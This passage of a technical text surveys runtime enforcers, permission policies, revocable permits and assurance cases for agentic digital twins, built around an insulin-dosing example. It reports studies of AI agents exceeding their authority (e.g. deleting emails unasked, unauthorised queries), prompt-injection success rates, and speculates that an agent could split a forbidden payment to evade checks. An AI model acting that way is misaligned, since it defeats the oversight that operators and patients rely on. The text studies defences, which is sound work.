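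Some ordinary duties fall outside this class. Suppose a program must eventually close every resource it opens. If it always opens a new one before closing the last, it may eventually close every resource and yet always have one open, so the monitor can never release anything. A hospital twin that must eventually answer every complaint would have the same problem if another complaint were always waiting.

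Holding actions back also has physical limits. Ligatti and colleagues note that a monitor cannot wait for the reply to an email before deciding whether to send it. Insulin is worse, since a dose delivered an hour late is a different treatment and nobody can take back a delivered dose. For a twin, the extra power therefore probably matters more for data and records than for physical actions.

*Towards an Enforceable GDPR Specification* (2024), which applies enforcement to European data protection law, sorts actions by whether an enforcer can observe, suppress or cause them. For the glucose twin, an enforcer can observe the patient's glucose but not control it, and it can suppress a data transmission and cause an alert. A policy is *enforceable* if some enforcer can keep the system compliant at all times, and *transparently enforceable* if the enforcer can do so while intervening only when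 a violation would otherwise follow.

### Which ethical standards pass the test

Ethical standards differ a lot in how well they suit an enforcer.

| Standard | Example | What an enforcer can do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibition | Do not increase the dose on a low forecast (E1) | Block the command |
| Duty with a deadline | Alert a clinician within three minutes of forecasting danger | Send the alert itself before time runs out |
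| Open-ended duty | Eventually explain every withheld dose to the patient | Very little, until someone sets a deadline |
| Fairness across many people | Do not give one group of patients worse care than another | Very little, because no single patient's run reveals a violation |

Prohibitions are the easy case, as long as the enforcer can see and stop the action.

A duty with a deadline, such as sending an alert within three minutes, is also a safety property, because a missed deadline cannot be undone. Schneider nevertheless shows that a monitor that can only halt the program cannot enforce such a duty, because time keeps passing after the program stops. An enforcer that can send the alert itself can meet the deadline, but it controls only the sending. If the network is down or the clinician is asleep, it can satisfy the rule as written without getting the patient any help.

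Open-ended duties are harder to enforce. An enforcer could block the twin's other actions until it had explained the last withheld dose, but that would be unacceptable in an insulin pump. The practical answer is to give the duty a deadline by replacing "eventually" with "within a day". Someone has to choose the deadline, and that choice is partly ethical.

Fairness causes a deeper problem. Suppose a hospital twin orders urgent scans for 30% of men and 20% of women with the same symptoms. Each decision may be defensible by itself, so a monitor that follows one patient at a time would find nothing wrong. Engineers can partly solve this by treating the hospital's whole history as a single run and keeping counts so the enforcer can check a rule such as "the gap never exceeds five percentage points". But when the gap reaches the limit, the enforcer has to change the next patient's care because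 of how the twin treated earlier patients, and many people would think that unfair too.

Counting also cannot settle some questions about fairness, such as whether the twin would have ordered a scan for this woman if she had been a man. The answer depends on a run that never took place. Schneider similarly points out that watching one run cannot settle whether a program leaks a secret, because that depends partly on what the program would have done if the secret had been different.

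### How a SLEEC rule decides

De Sanctis and colleagues built SLEEC@run.time, an enforcer for ethical rules. In its simple rule syntax, an optional *scope* limits a rule to a setting, such as mealtime. IF and THEN give the default duty, and each exception has the form UNLESS … IN WHICH CASE. AFTER delays a duty, while WITHIN … OTHERWISE sets a deadline and a fallback. One of the robot's rules closely resembles E2. If someone asks for the patient's data, the robot shares them, unless the patient has not consented or the person lacks authorisation, in which case it refuses and explains why.

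To write E3 this way, the designers must finally define "danger". Since the patient is refusing insulin, assume that danger means a forecast above 300 mg/dL, a threshold invented for the example. E3 then becomes:

- IF the patient refuses the dose THEN withhold the dose
- UNLESS the forecast is above 300 IN WHICH CASE withhold the dose AND alert a clinician WITHIN 3 minutes OTHERWISE call the emergency contact

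Now consider two sets of conditions:

| Patient refuses? | Forecast (mg/dL) | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 180 | Withhold the dose |
| Yes | 320 | Withhold the dose and alert a clinician |

The default condition holds in both cases. In the second, the exception also holds and replaces the default duty, so the exception has to repeat "withhold the dose". If the designers left those words out, the rule would not require the twin to respect the refusal when the forecast was dangerous.

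The priority of the last true exception needs a qualification, which comes from the logic that De Sanctis and colleagues adopt from Troquard, De Sanctis and colleagues (2023), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules*. Let C₀ be the default condition, C₁, C₂ and so on the exceptions in order, and O₀, O₁, O₂ the corresponding duties. Then duty Oᵢ applies when

C₀ ∧ C₁ ∧ … ∧ Cᵢ ∧ ¬Cᵢ₊₁

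An exception therefore takes effect only if its condition and all earlier ones are true and the next one, if there is one, is false. Troquard and colleagues give the example of a care robot that is asked to open the curtains. It opens them by default. If the user is undressed, it refuses and explains why, but if the user is also highly distressed, it opens them anyway. If the user is distressed but dressed, the exception for distress has no effect, which does no harm here because the robot opens the curtains by default.

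The order can matter much more. To resolve E3's conflict with E2 over alerts, the designers could add a final exception to E3 for patients who have withdrawn consent, which would require withholding the dose and warning the patient instead. This removes the conflict, though it may not be the right way to resolve it.

Suppose the exception about consent came before the one about danger. Take a patient who has given consent, refuses a dose and has a forecast of 320. The exception about consent is false, so the evaluation stops there and the default applies. The twin withholds the dose and alerts nobody. Patients who agreed to share their data would never get an alert, even though the rule would look reasonable in English.

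Something similar happens in the robot's published rules. At mealtime, if the patient is not ready, the robot gives a reminder to eat. There are three exceptions, in this order:

- if the patient is asleep, the robot gently wakes them within five minutes, or else alerts a nurse;
- if the patient is in REM sleep, it lets them sleep and informs a nurse;
- if the patient is at risk of hypoglycaemia (dangerously low glucose), it alerts a nurse.

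The formula applies the hypoglycaemia exception only to patients in REM sleep. An at-risk patient who is awake gets a reminder to eat. One in another stage of sleep gets a gentle wake-up call, and the nurse gets an alert only if that fails. This may be intentional, since eating is a sensible response to low glucose, but a nurse reading the rule would probably expect an alert in every case.

De Sanctis and colleagues acknowledge a related limit in their exercise rule, which has the robot ask about physical problems only after trying encouragement. They think the robot's ordinary control program should handle severe physical problems, outside the SLEEC rules.

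Troquard and colleagues also prove that checking whether a set of SLEEC rules implies a given duty is coNP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. Enforcement while the twin runs is usually easier, because sensors have already determined which conditions are true and the enforcer only needs to look up the result.

### From the rule to the robot

SLEEC@run.time stores its rules as an abstract state machine, a formalism whose steps apply instructions of the form "if this condition holds, update these values". Each SLEEC rule becomes a chain of such instructions, at most one of which applies. De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues (2026), in *A Process to Enforce Ethical Requirements of Autonomous Systems at Runtime*, chose the formalism largely because a computer can execute it directly. The enforcer therefore runs the same model that engineers analysed before deployment, which removes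 one possible source of error.

The engineers can also add invariants, for example that the robot never has duties to open and close the door at the same time. A useful invariant for the glucose twin would be that it never has to send an alert and withhold all data at the same time.

The enforcer works in a loop of four stages:

1. *Monitor.* It reads the robot's sensors and turns the readings into conditions. A room at 26°C or more, for example, counts as "too warm".
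2. *Analyse.* It evaluates the rules to see which conditions hold.
3. *Plan.* It outputs the resulting duties, along with any delays or deadlines.
4. *Execute.* It translates the duties into tasks and passes them to the robot, which drops any conflicting plans and carries them out.

The rules are separate from the robot's program, so people can replace them while the robot is running. The robot can plan by any method, including machine learning.

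The last stage is a weak point for a twin that controls something dangerous. The enforcer gives instructions that the robot's own software is supposed to put ahead of everything else, but the enforcer does not sit between the planner and the motors. De Sanctis and colleagues recognise this risk and treat a robot that does not fulfil its duties as having left the ethically acceptable region. For E1, placing the enforcer directly in front of the pump would be safer, because it could then block any forbidden command.

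### What the tests found

De Sanctis and colleagues tested the system with the nine rules for the diabetes-coaching robot. They generated 750 cases with randomly chosen conditions and worked out which duties should follow from the rules in each. The enforcer's output matched these duties in all 750 cases.

This is good evidence that the enforcer executes the rules as written, but almost no evidence that the rules are right, because the expected answers came from the same rules. For example, the published rule for starting a training session probably contains a mistaken "not". The rule covers a patient who wants the door closed for privacy when the room is too warm. As printed, the robot asks permission to leave the door open unless it has *not* yet asked, in which case it does nothing, so it would never ask for the first time. If the executable model contained the same mistake, all 750 cases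 could still match the expected answers.

The test software also simulated the sensor inputs and the robot's responses. It supplied "the patient is asleep" as a fact, whereas a real robot would have to work this out from a camera or a smartwatch and would sometimes be wrong.

The resulting duty arrived an average of 76.1 milliseconds after conditions changed, and 104 milliseconds at most. The rule engine accounted for only 1.68 milliseconds of the average, and much of the rest came from the software around it. This is fast enough for a glucose twin, whose sensor might report every few minutes, but a car travelling at 30 metres per second would cover about three metres in 104 milliseconds. The enforcer ran on a workstation on the same local network as the robot, so using a distant server would add to the delay.

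To test how the system scales, De Sanctis and colleagues generated 110 synthetic rule sets with 10 to 60 rules each and 2 to 20 clauses per rule, and ran 50 cases on each set. Evaluation time grew slightly faster than the square of the total number of clauses, so doubling the clauses roughly quadrupled the time. Existing rule sets are small, though. The largest they compared has 39 rules, and evaluating a synthetic set of similar size took about 15 milliseconds. Speed would become a problem only with many hundreds of clauses, and by then people would probably struggle to understand the rules.

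They also showed that a humanoid robot could carry out the exercise rule, for instance by displaying an exercise or asking a patient how to continue. The syntax can express timed duties such as "alert a clinician within three minutes", but the prototype did not implement them, so they have not shown that the robot can meet such a deadline.

### Enforcers for language-model agents

Many agentic twins will probably plan with a large language model, and researchers have built several enforcers for such agents since 2025. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) reports some of the broadest tests.

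An AgentSpec rule has a trigger, a check and a response. The trigger is an event, such as a pending money transfer by the agent. The check is a condition, for example that the recipient is not a family member. If the condition holds, the enforcer can stop the agent, ask the user, carry out a preset action, or have the language model reconsider. The last option is the weakest safeguard because it returns the decision to the model that the enforcer is supposed to check.

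Wang and colleagues tested hand-written rules on three kinds of agent. They gave the first, which wrote and ran code, 750 risky requests. They report that the rules caught over 90% of unsafe executions. In their detailed counts, the agent tried to run code 422 times and the rules flagged 333 of these attempts, or 79%. The share rises to about 91% without two categories in which the agent's code turned out not to contain the relevant flaw, which presumably explains the headline figure. Human reviewers let 58 of the 333 flagged programs run because they were harmless, so if the rules had asked the user before acting, about one in six interruptions would have been unnecessary.

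The next agent controlled a household robot. Without the enforcer, it carried out many hazardous instructions, including 69% of those that would damage property. With the enforcer, it carried out none in any of ten hazard categories. One rule, which stops the robot from pouring liquid onto anything not on an approved list, handled 96 cases. The share of safe tasks that the robot completed fell slightly, from 58.62% to 54.26%. The third agent, a simulated self-driving car, obeyed the rules in all eight scenarios that had previously led to violations or failures.

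These results are impressive, but Wang and colleagues wrote the rules already knowing the test hazards. The tests show that an enforcer can stop dangers the rule writers anticipated, but are weaker evidence that it can stop new ones.

Checking the rules took at most about three milliseconds, while the agents needed 10 to 25 seconds for a task. Writing the rules takes much more effort, so Wang and colleagues also had a language model, OpenAI's o1, write them. Its rules caught 87% of the risky code and prevented violations in five of the eight driving scenarios. Some rules were too narrow and protected only the sensitive files named in the examples. Others were too broad, such as a rule against dangerous pouring that banned all pouring and stopped the robot from watering a houseplant. Current models would probably do better than o1, which is now two years old, but a person would still have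 to check for both kinds of mistake.

Enforcement need not make an agent less useful. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) adds small checks on an agent's tool calls (its requests to other software) and on the state of the database it uses. On the paper's benchmark, these checks increased the share of tasks the agent completed by blocking forbidden database changes that would have made a task impossible to finish. A twin that keeps patient records could benefit in the same way.

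A more serious limitation is that rules about single actions can miss harmful sequences. As in Schneider's example, reading a patient's file and sending a message may each be fine, but sending a message after reading the file may not be. *VIGIL* (2026) addresses this by checking the whole history of an agent's tool calls against rules in temporal logic, and it can identify the call that broke a rule. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) also monitors sequences, but on recordings of past runs. Recordings make it easy to compare different rules on the same behaviour, but they cannot show how an agent would react to being blocked.

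De Sanctis and colleagues worked with robots, and Wang and colleagues with coding agents, a household robot and cars, so none of these tests involved a digital twin. The nearest match in theory may be *Runtime Enforcement of Hybrid System Properties* (2026), which covers systems whose quantities change continuously between discrete events, as glucose does between doses. Its enforcer treats the controller as a black box, checks its output at every clock tick, and changes it only when the output would break the rule.

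A twin's enforcer also relies on the twin's own forecast to apply E1, a problem that a robot's enforcer may not have. One partial remedy is to connect the enforcer directly to the glucose sensor and have it block a dose increase if either the forecast or the latest reading is below 70. This would not catch a fall that has not yet appeared in the readings, but it would stop the twin from raising the dose when the patient's glucose is already low.

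## Limiting what the twin has authority to do

An enforcer judges the glucose twin's actions one by one. Another approach is to decide in advance which kinds of action the twin may take. Its operator might let it change the insulin dose by up to one unit and send readings to one named clinic, but give it no authority to order medicines, contact an insurer or raise its own limits.

The reason to limit the twin's authority is that questions about authority are usually easier to answer than ethical ones. For example, the twin cannot tell whether a patient understood a consent form, but it can check whether the consent record authorises it to send readings to a particular clinic that day. Someone still has to make an ethical choice about what to authorise, but only once for each kind of action, and before anything urgent happens.

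*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) defines the main terms. A party's authority is everything it may access and every effect it may produce, while a permission covers one specific operation. A grant passes part of a user's authority to an agent under stated conditions. An approval is a person's explicit confirmation of a sensitive step.

Two old principles of computer security apply here. Under least privilege, an agent gets only the permissions its task needs. Under complete mediation, the system checks every protected operation. Both are harder to apply to agents that choose their own route to a goal. Suppose the glucose twin has to prepare a weekly report. It could calculate the averages on the patient's phone or send the readings to an outside service. The report would look the same, but sending the readings would disclose them to another company, which permission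 to read them does not cover.

### Policies outside the agent

The easiest way to limit an agent is to tell it what its limits are. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested how well this works on 286 tasks, with nothing in the software to stop the agents from overstepping. A typical failure would be deleting emails when the user only asked which ones to delete. The agents exceeded their authority in 19.2% of 6,864 runs. The rate ranged from 10.5% to 26.6% depending on the model and its set-up, and more reasoning barely changed the average.

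Vague instructions are part of the problem. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) gave ten models short scenarios in which it was often unclear whether the user had permitted an action. Every model asked the user less often when carrying out the task than when only judging a proposed action, and one model's rate fell from 47.5% to 4.2%. But in cases where a written policy determined the right decision, the three models tested scored between 97.3% and 100%.

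This is a good reason to write limits down explicitly, but a weaker reason to let the agent apply them. Even a 2% error rate would be far too high for an insulin pump, and an ordinary program can apply an explicit rule every time. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) gives the example of "Handle my travel", an instruction that sets no spending limit and leaves open who may see identity documents. It recommends translating such instructions into named resources, permitted operations, limits on value and time, and conditions for renewal.

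*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) keeps the policy in a monitor outside the agent. The policy is written in Datalog, a logic language. Before each action, the monitor looks first for a rule that denies it, then for one that allows it, and applies a default if it finds neither. The rules can refer to earlier events, such as whether a supervisor approved this agent in this session.

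They tried this on a group of agents that look for links between drugs and health outcomes. The agents may query a US government database of drug labels only with a supervisor's approval and on behalf of a user with the right role. They made 40 unauthorised queries in 15 runs without the monitor and none with it. All 15 answers were correct in both conditions. The agents had skipped a required step that they could complete once the monitor blocked them. Going back to complete it helped raise the average run time from 59 to 67 seconds.

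Strict policies can reduce an agent's usefulness much more than that. Palumbo and colleagues also ran their monitor with a strict policy taken from another system, FIDES, on a benchmark where attackers hide instructions in the data an agent reads. That policy cut successful attacks from 14.1% to 0.6%, but also cut the share of ordinary tasks completed from 83.7% to 33.2%. Their own more fine-grained policy let 0.9% of attacks succeed and kept task completion at 62.5%.

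Uchibeke (2026), in *Before the Tool Call*, goes further and blames agents' overstepping on missing authorisation checks rather than on how developers train the models. Uchibeke's company develops a system that checks each action against a signed list of the agent's capabilities and limits, and denies the action if the checking service is unavailable. In a public contest, attackers successfully manipulated the model 74.6% of the time under a permissive policy and in none of 879 attempts under a restrictive one. This is strong evidence that a firm limit holds even when the model has been fooled. It does not show that the limits are the right ones, and Uchibeke concedes that the system does not protect against harmful side effects of authorised actions.

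Industrial twins already have a standard for access rules, *Part 4* (2026) from the Industrial Digital Twin Association (IDTA). It denies access unless a rule allows it. Rules can depend on the time, the user's role or the machine's current state, so an operator could allow remote changes only while a machine is idle. The standard also requires logs of unauthorised attempts and rule changes. However, it mainly governs who may read or change a twin. Active twins that resemble agents are "basically" out of its scope, although its definitions can be used for them.

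How well a policy works also depends on who writes it. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise an agent through a simulated day. Some reviewed each action individually. Others first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories, such as spending money. The rule writers blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and they had personally approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead. A hospital's safety engineers would presumably write firmer rules, but a patient who configures a twin at home may well act as these participants did.

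### Permits that depend on evidence

A fixed policy might let the glucose twin adjust the dose, but this authority makes sense only while the sensor works and the forecast is current. If the sensor fails, the operator could suspend the whole twin, but this would also stop actions that do not need the sensor. Suspending only the failed component could allow other actions that indirectly depend on it to continue.

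Roy (2026), in *SCOPE-DT*, proposes a framework for agentic digital twins that links each action to the evidence and services it depends on. Agents propose actions, and a separate service decides whether to authorise them. Each dependency is either valid or invalid at a given moment. For a group of dependencies Q, the action requires that

number of valid dependencies in Q ≥ k

If k equals the size of the group, every member must be valid (an AND condition). If k is 1, one valid member is enough (OR). Any value in between requires a quorum, such as two of three temperature sensors. Designers can nest these conditions, and an action loses its support only when the combined condition fails.

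When an action has support, the service can issue an execution permit for it. The permit lists the dependencies that supported the action at that moment and records the version number of each, which Roy calls its epoch. Whenever a dependency's validity changes, its version number goes up. The permit is valid at time t if

b(t) = V(t) ∧ [e_d(t) = ê_d for every d in S]

Here S is the set of dependencies listed on the permit, ê_d is the version of dependency d recorded on the permit, and e_d(t) is the current version. V(t) covers the ordinary checks that the permit is authentic, unrevoked and unexpired, and that it matches the requested action, target and type of operation.

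A valid permit is necessary but not sufficient. The twin may carry out a normal action only if

φ(t) ∧ p(t) ∧ b(t) ∧ r(t)

where φ(t) means that the action's dependency conditions hold, p(t) that the action complies with current policy, b(t) that the permit is valid, and r(t) that no recovery duty from an earlier incident is outstanding. An enforcement point checks all four before every step that has an outside effect, and withholds the step if it cannot determine the current state.

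### Consent as a dependency

E2, the rule that the twin sends no data without valid consent, fits this framework well. Suppose that sending readings to the clinic requires

consent record ∧ clinic's security certificate ∧ (home internet ∨ mobile network)

and that the twin holds a permit based on the consent record, the certificate and the home internet connection. The version numbers below are invented.

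| Event | Consent record | Do the conditions hold? | Original permit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The service issues the permit | Valid, version 7 | Yes | Valid |
| The mobile network fails | Valid, version 7 | Yes | Valid |
| The patient withdraws consent | Withdrawn, version 8 | No | Void |
| The patient consents again | Valid, version 9 | Yes | Void |

The mobile network's failure has no effect because the permit does not rely on that network. If the home connection failed instead, the permit would become void even though the mobile network could carry the data, and the twin would need a new permit.

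The last row shows why version numbers are useful. A system that checked only whether consent was valid would let the twin keep using the old permit after the patient consented again. But the new consent might be narrower, covering glucose readings but not location. Requiring the twin to apply for a new permit ensures that the action is checked against the current consent.

Model checking exposed a related fault in E2, where a patient withdraws consent while a message is in transit. Roy requires the enforcement point to combine its final check with the start of the action, so that no update can occur between them. This ensures that the permit is valid when the message is sent. If the patient withdraws consent after that, the permit becomes void, but nobody yet knows whether the data arrived. Someone has to find out, and the clinic may have to delete the data, though a member of staff may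 already have read them.

### Getting authority back

In Roy's framework, repairing a failed dependency does not by itself restore the twin's authority. Suppose the connection to the insulin pump drops just after the twin orders two units. When the connection returns, the sensor, forecast and pump all work. A system that checked only these three would let the twin order the next dose, and the patient could get too much insulin if the pump had already delivered the two units.

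The framework therefore creates recovery duties after each incident, which depend on what went wrong:

- If evidence was stale or missing, the twin needs new evidence.
- If someone compromised the source of the evidence, the operator must first establish a source that it can trust.
- If an action took partial effect, the operator may have to compensate for it, for instance by reversing a payment.
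- If the outcome is uncertain, someone must establish it from an authoritative record, such as the pump's delivery log.

These recovery steps need their own permits, so an incident does not become an excuse for wider powers. If two incidents overlap, the twin regains normal authority over an action only after the duties from both are complete.

### What the simulations found

Roy simulated 288 runs covering manufacturing energy management, banking payments and insurance claims. Each run had one of eight kinds of incident, such as a shared service failing or an attacker compromising a signing key. The runs contained 74,719 proposed actions, and Roy compared SCOPE-DT with four other ways of responding. Ranges in the table cover the three domains.

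| Method | Unsafe executions, % of all proposals | Unaffected safe actions completed, % | Authority restored too early, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspend everything | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Isolate a fixed local area | 10.84–12.39 | 94.83–95.13 | 10.64 |
| Follow dependency links | 2.72–3.25 | 100 | 9.78 |
| Re-evaluate the full policy | 0.67–0.97 | 97.17–97.48 | 5.22 |
| SCOPE-DT | 0.66–0.94 | 96.35–96.69 | 0.93 |

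An unsafe execution here is an action the twin carried out without valid support, whether or not it would have hurt anyone. The percentages are shares of all proposals, so they are smaller than the shares of unsafe proposals would be. Isolating a local area let through 11 to 12% of all proposals as unsafe executions, so at least that share must have been unsafe. SCOPE-DT therefore let through at most about 8% of the unsafe proposals.

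SCOPE-DT is much safer than local isolation and about as safe as re-evaluating the full policy. In manufacturing, the rate of unsafe execution was 0.66% with SCOPE-DT and 0.67% with full re-evaluation. The two methods apply the same dependency conditions and gave identical results in six of the eight kinds of incident. In the other two, SCOPE-DT blocked some additional actions as a precaution, which slightly reduced unsafe executions but also stopped more legitimate work. When several failures coincided, for example, it completed 91.97% of unaffected safe actions, compared with 95.36% for full re-evaluation.

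The case for SCOPE-DT therefore rests mostly on restoration, where its error rate is 0.93% and full re-evaluation's is 5.22%. Explicit recovery duties would plausibly help, but these figures are weak evidence of how much. Roy generated the restoration times from a different recovery model for each method, so the gap partly reflects the assumptions in those models. The same is true of SCOPE-DT's apparent speed advantage, which Roy calculated from an assumed time per dependency instead of timing a working system.

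The safety labels are synthetic too. A program generated the proposals and decided which were safe, using chosen probabilities for failures and replacement support. Roy also excludes agent behaviour from the evaluation, so the simulations cannot show how a real agent would react to losing a permit. It might wait, or look for another route to the same goal, such as splitting one forbidden payment into several permitted ones.

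A separate test compared SCOPE-DT with a cruder system that cancels every permit whenever anything changes. After changes unrelated to a given permit, the cruder system rejected all the valid permits, while SCOPE-DT rejected 0.34% of them. After relevant changes, SCOPE-DT accepted 0.45% of the permits that should have been void, and the cruder system accepted none. Comparing two version numbers is exact, so Roy attributes such errors to inaccurate dependency records and sets their frequency as a parameter of the simulation. If consent records had the same error rate, the twin could keep sending data after about one withdrawal in 220.

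### Authority that has already spread

Withdrawing a permit works only if every action must still pass through an enforcement point. Suppose the glucose twin has scheduled a cloud service to upload readings every night. When the patient withdraws consent, the twin's permit becomes void, but the uploads continue because the cloud service accepted the job weeks ago.

*Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes a similar case in which an operator cancels a task, revokes its access token and sees the program exit, yet a message already in a queue still takes effect. In their remedy, a central ledger first retires the old authority so that nobody can issue new permissions under it. Every service that could produce an effect then installs a "fence", which rejects anything that relies on the old authority. In their tests, a late action still went through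 in two runs that only cancelled the task and in one that only updated the ledger. The fences stopped it in all four runs that used them, including one after a restart.

If a service does not reply, the method records the result as "indeterminate", and the operator cannot assume that the authority has ended. The patient would then see a message that the withdrawal is still pending with one company, which is less reassuring than a confirmation but more accurate.

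Revoking too much is also a mistake. An agent at the clinic might handle the patient's data under both a treatment agreement and a separate research agreement. If the patient leaves the research project, the agent should keep its authority for treatment. *VERA* (2026) therefore revokes a single link in a chain of delegation and lets any agent with another valid source of authority keep working, much as an OR condition does in SCOPE-DT. *Subjects, Not Authors* (2026) ties an agent's authority to the data-sharing agreement, so revoking the agreement ends the authority without anyone having to revoke a separate credential. This works only if the system checks at every decision whether the agreement is still in force.

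### Credentials for agents from other organisations

The clinic receives data and forecasts from other organisations' software, and needs to know which software to accept them from. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) says an outside party should be able to verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent acts for a specific person, and that the agent has the necessary permissions.

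Li, Cai and Bai (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Participation Governance for Verifiable AI Agents in Open Digital Twin Ecosystems*, built a prototype for this with a clinic agent, a digital twin agent and an agent for wearable sensors. Each has a verifiable credential, a digitally signed statement that other parties can check for tampering. A recognised authority, such as a hospital, issues it. An agent may take part in a task only if

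Verify = ValidReg ∧ CapMatch ∧ PolicyMatch

The first condition, on identity, is that an authorised issuer registered the agent and its credential is neither expired nor revoked. The second is that the agent's listed capabilities cover the role it requests. For example, an agent that can assess cardiac risk may act as a risk assessor, while one that only monitors heart rate may just supply data. The last condition is checked by comparing the agent's policy commitments, such as compliance with health privacy law, with those the task requires.

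The full credential stays in ordinary storage. A blockchain, a shared ledger that no single institution can secretly alter, holds the credential's fingerprint, status and expiry date. An agent that passes all three checks gets access for a limited time.

The prototype also keeps an interaction log that agents can add to but nobody can delete from. It rechecks an agent's credential for each new entry, so an agent that loses its credential halfway through a task can add nothing more. Investigators can later trace a prediction to the agent that made it and the role it held. Whether such a log satisfies a legal duty to keep records is a separate question. Refusing a log entry also does not stop an agent from acting. Unless a pump, for example, waits for a successful entry before acting on a command, an agent with a revoked credential could still operate it without leaving a record.

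Revocation takes effect within about the time it takes to add one block to the blockchain and process the agent's next request. On Ethereum's main network, a new block appears every 12 seconds. This delay is short enough for removing an agent from a research project but too long for stopping a dose that is about to be given. Logging is the most expensive part, accounting for about 90% of the computing fees in a session with three agents and 30 log entries.

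Li and colleagues tried 11 attacks, including expired credentials, altered credentials, and an agent with the right capability but the wrong policy. The system rejected all 11 and accepted 100 legitimate requests in a row. A baseline with only a simple register of agents accepted every attack, including one by an unregistered agent. Because this baseline is so weak, the comparison is little evidence of how the system would do against a serious competitor. The tests do show that the checks work as designed against attacks the designers had thought of.

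Li and colleagues stress that admitting an agent does not validate its advice. The checks cover who issued the credential and what it contains, but they don't examine individual forecasts. A fully accredited glucose twin can still forecast 140 mg/dL for a patient who is heading for 60. Similarly, the policy check can confirm that an agent's credential includes a commitment to obtain consent, but not that a particular patient has consented to a particular transfer.

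Learning makes this problem worse because the prototype's fingerprint covers only the names of the agent's capabilities and policies. If a twin retrained its forecasting model and its forecasts got worse, the fingerprint would stay the same and the credential would remain valid until someone noticed and revoked it.

### Authorised but wrong

An authorised action can still be wrong, which is the most basic objection to relying on authority. Suppose the glucose twin has a valid permit, a working sensor and a forecast of 150 mg/dL, and raises the dose by the one unit it is allowed. The patient is about to go for a long run, which will lower their glucose further. The twin has stayed within its authority and has not broken E1, yet it has put the patient at risk. Palumbo and colleagues state that their guarantee does not cover unsafe actions that the policy permits.

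Narrower authority reduces the damage from such mistakes. A twin limited to one unit can do less harm than one limited to ten, and a limit on the daily total would stop it from repeating the same small mistake over and over. But every reduction also rules out some helpful actions. Someone has to weigh the harm prevented against the help lost, which requires some of the ethical judgement that the approach was supposed to avoid.

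Dependency records can also be incomplete. The designers could have listed the patient's planned run as a dependency, or a new medicine that changes how the body responds to insulin, if they had thought of it. If nobody listed the medicine, it has no version number, so starting to take it doesn't void any permit. Records can also be wrong about structure. Designers might treat two glucose sensors as alternatives when both send their readings through the same phone. The OR condition would then treat the sensors as redundant, even though a flat phone battery would cut off both.

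Roy acknowledges that missing links and misclassified requirements weaken the framework, and suggests introducing it in phases, starting with monitoring and restrictions that operators review. This would probably expose some gaps, because staff would see which actions the system had wrongly allowed or held back. It would be less likely to reveal a missing dependency that matters only in a rare emergency.

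Withholding any action whose support is uncertain is a sensible default for payments and data. An insulin pump needs an exception, because withholding insulin is itself dangerous. The designers could define a preset background dose as a separate action that depends on very little, perhaps only a working pump and a recent prescription. If the forecast or the network failed, the twin would lose its authority to adjust the dose, and the pump would continue at the rate the doctor had set.

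## Assurance cases, standards and audits

Proof, enforcement and permits each cover part of E2, the rule that the glucose twin sends no data without valid consent. A model checker can show that the gateway discards data after a patient withdraws consent, but this helps only if every message goes through the gateway. A permit depends on the consent record, which may be wrong. No single tool shows that a patient's data go only where the patient agreed, so someone has to explain why the tools together are enough.

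An assurance case puts that explanation in writing so that outsiders can inspect it. A patients' group or a hospital ethics committee probably cannot rerun a model checker, but it can read an argument, find an assumption it doubts and ask for evidence. An assurance case can also cover standards that nobody can reduce to a formula, because the evidence can include interviews and expert judgement as well as proofs.

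### The parts of an assurance case

Engineers have written assurance cases for safety-critical systems for decades, and the UK's Civil Aviation Authority recommends them. *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity of an AI-enabled Digital Twin* (Keane, Pepper and colleagues, 2026) sets out a recent example in detail. The twin models the high-altitude UK airspace that the London Area Control Centre manages, and its main use is to train and test AI agents for air traffic control. Its makers are the Alan Turing Institute (the UK's national institute for data science and AI), the University of Exeter and NATS, the country's leading provider of air traffic services.

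The case has these elements:

- The goal claim is the conclusion, here that the twin has enough accuracy and fidelity for its intended uses.
- The context fixes what the words in the goal mean, such as which airspace and which uses.
- A strategy splits the argument into parts and makes no claim of its own.
- Property claims are narrower statements about the system that people can test.
- Evidence supports a property claim, for example a test result or a document.
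- Assumptions are things the argument takes for granted.
- Justifications give reasons for the team's choices, such as why it used one measure of accuracy and not another.

The strategies in the airspace case follow the order in which data move through the twin. The first compares the twin's input data with the real world. The second compares the twin's replay of past traffic with the input data, the third compares its predictions with the replay, and the fourth covers the AI agents that use the twin. Checking each stage separately helps the team locate errors. For example, the twin treats an instruction to fly at "greater than" a certain speed as one to fly at exactly that speed. Without a separate check on the replay, the team might blame the resulting error on the prediction model.

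One branch of the argument concerns practice scenarios, which the twin can generate with a large language model. The property claim is that OpenAI's GPT-5 produces the scenario a user asks for. As evidence, the team ran benchmarks that varied the number of aircraft from 2 to 30, the scenario's length, and the number of routes and crossings, and averaged the results over ten artificial sectors. The case assumes a pass mark of 100%, on the grounds that reading the request correctly is both necessary and possible. GPT-5 reached 100% on every measure once the software reported its mistakes and let it try again.

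Laying out the argument this way lets a reader see what to question. "Possible" is an odd reason for a pass mark, since a team could use it to justify whatever score its system gets. It does no harm here because the mark is already the maximum. The team also assumes that somebody else has adequately documented and verified GPT-5's own training, which is a much bigger assumption. The benchmarks cover only simple requests. For complicated ones, such as two aircraft in line with a third crossing their path, the team proposes that human controllers rate the results.

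Keane and colleagues do not claim to have assured the twin yet. Their assurance case is unfinished and for now omits safety, security, explainability and ethics. The twin trains and informs agents but does not control real aircraft. The case therefore demonstrates the method well, but does not test whether the method can hold a twin that acts to an ethical standard.

### The Gemini Principles and the Turing Institute's trials

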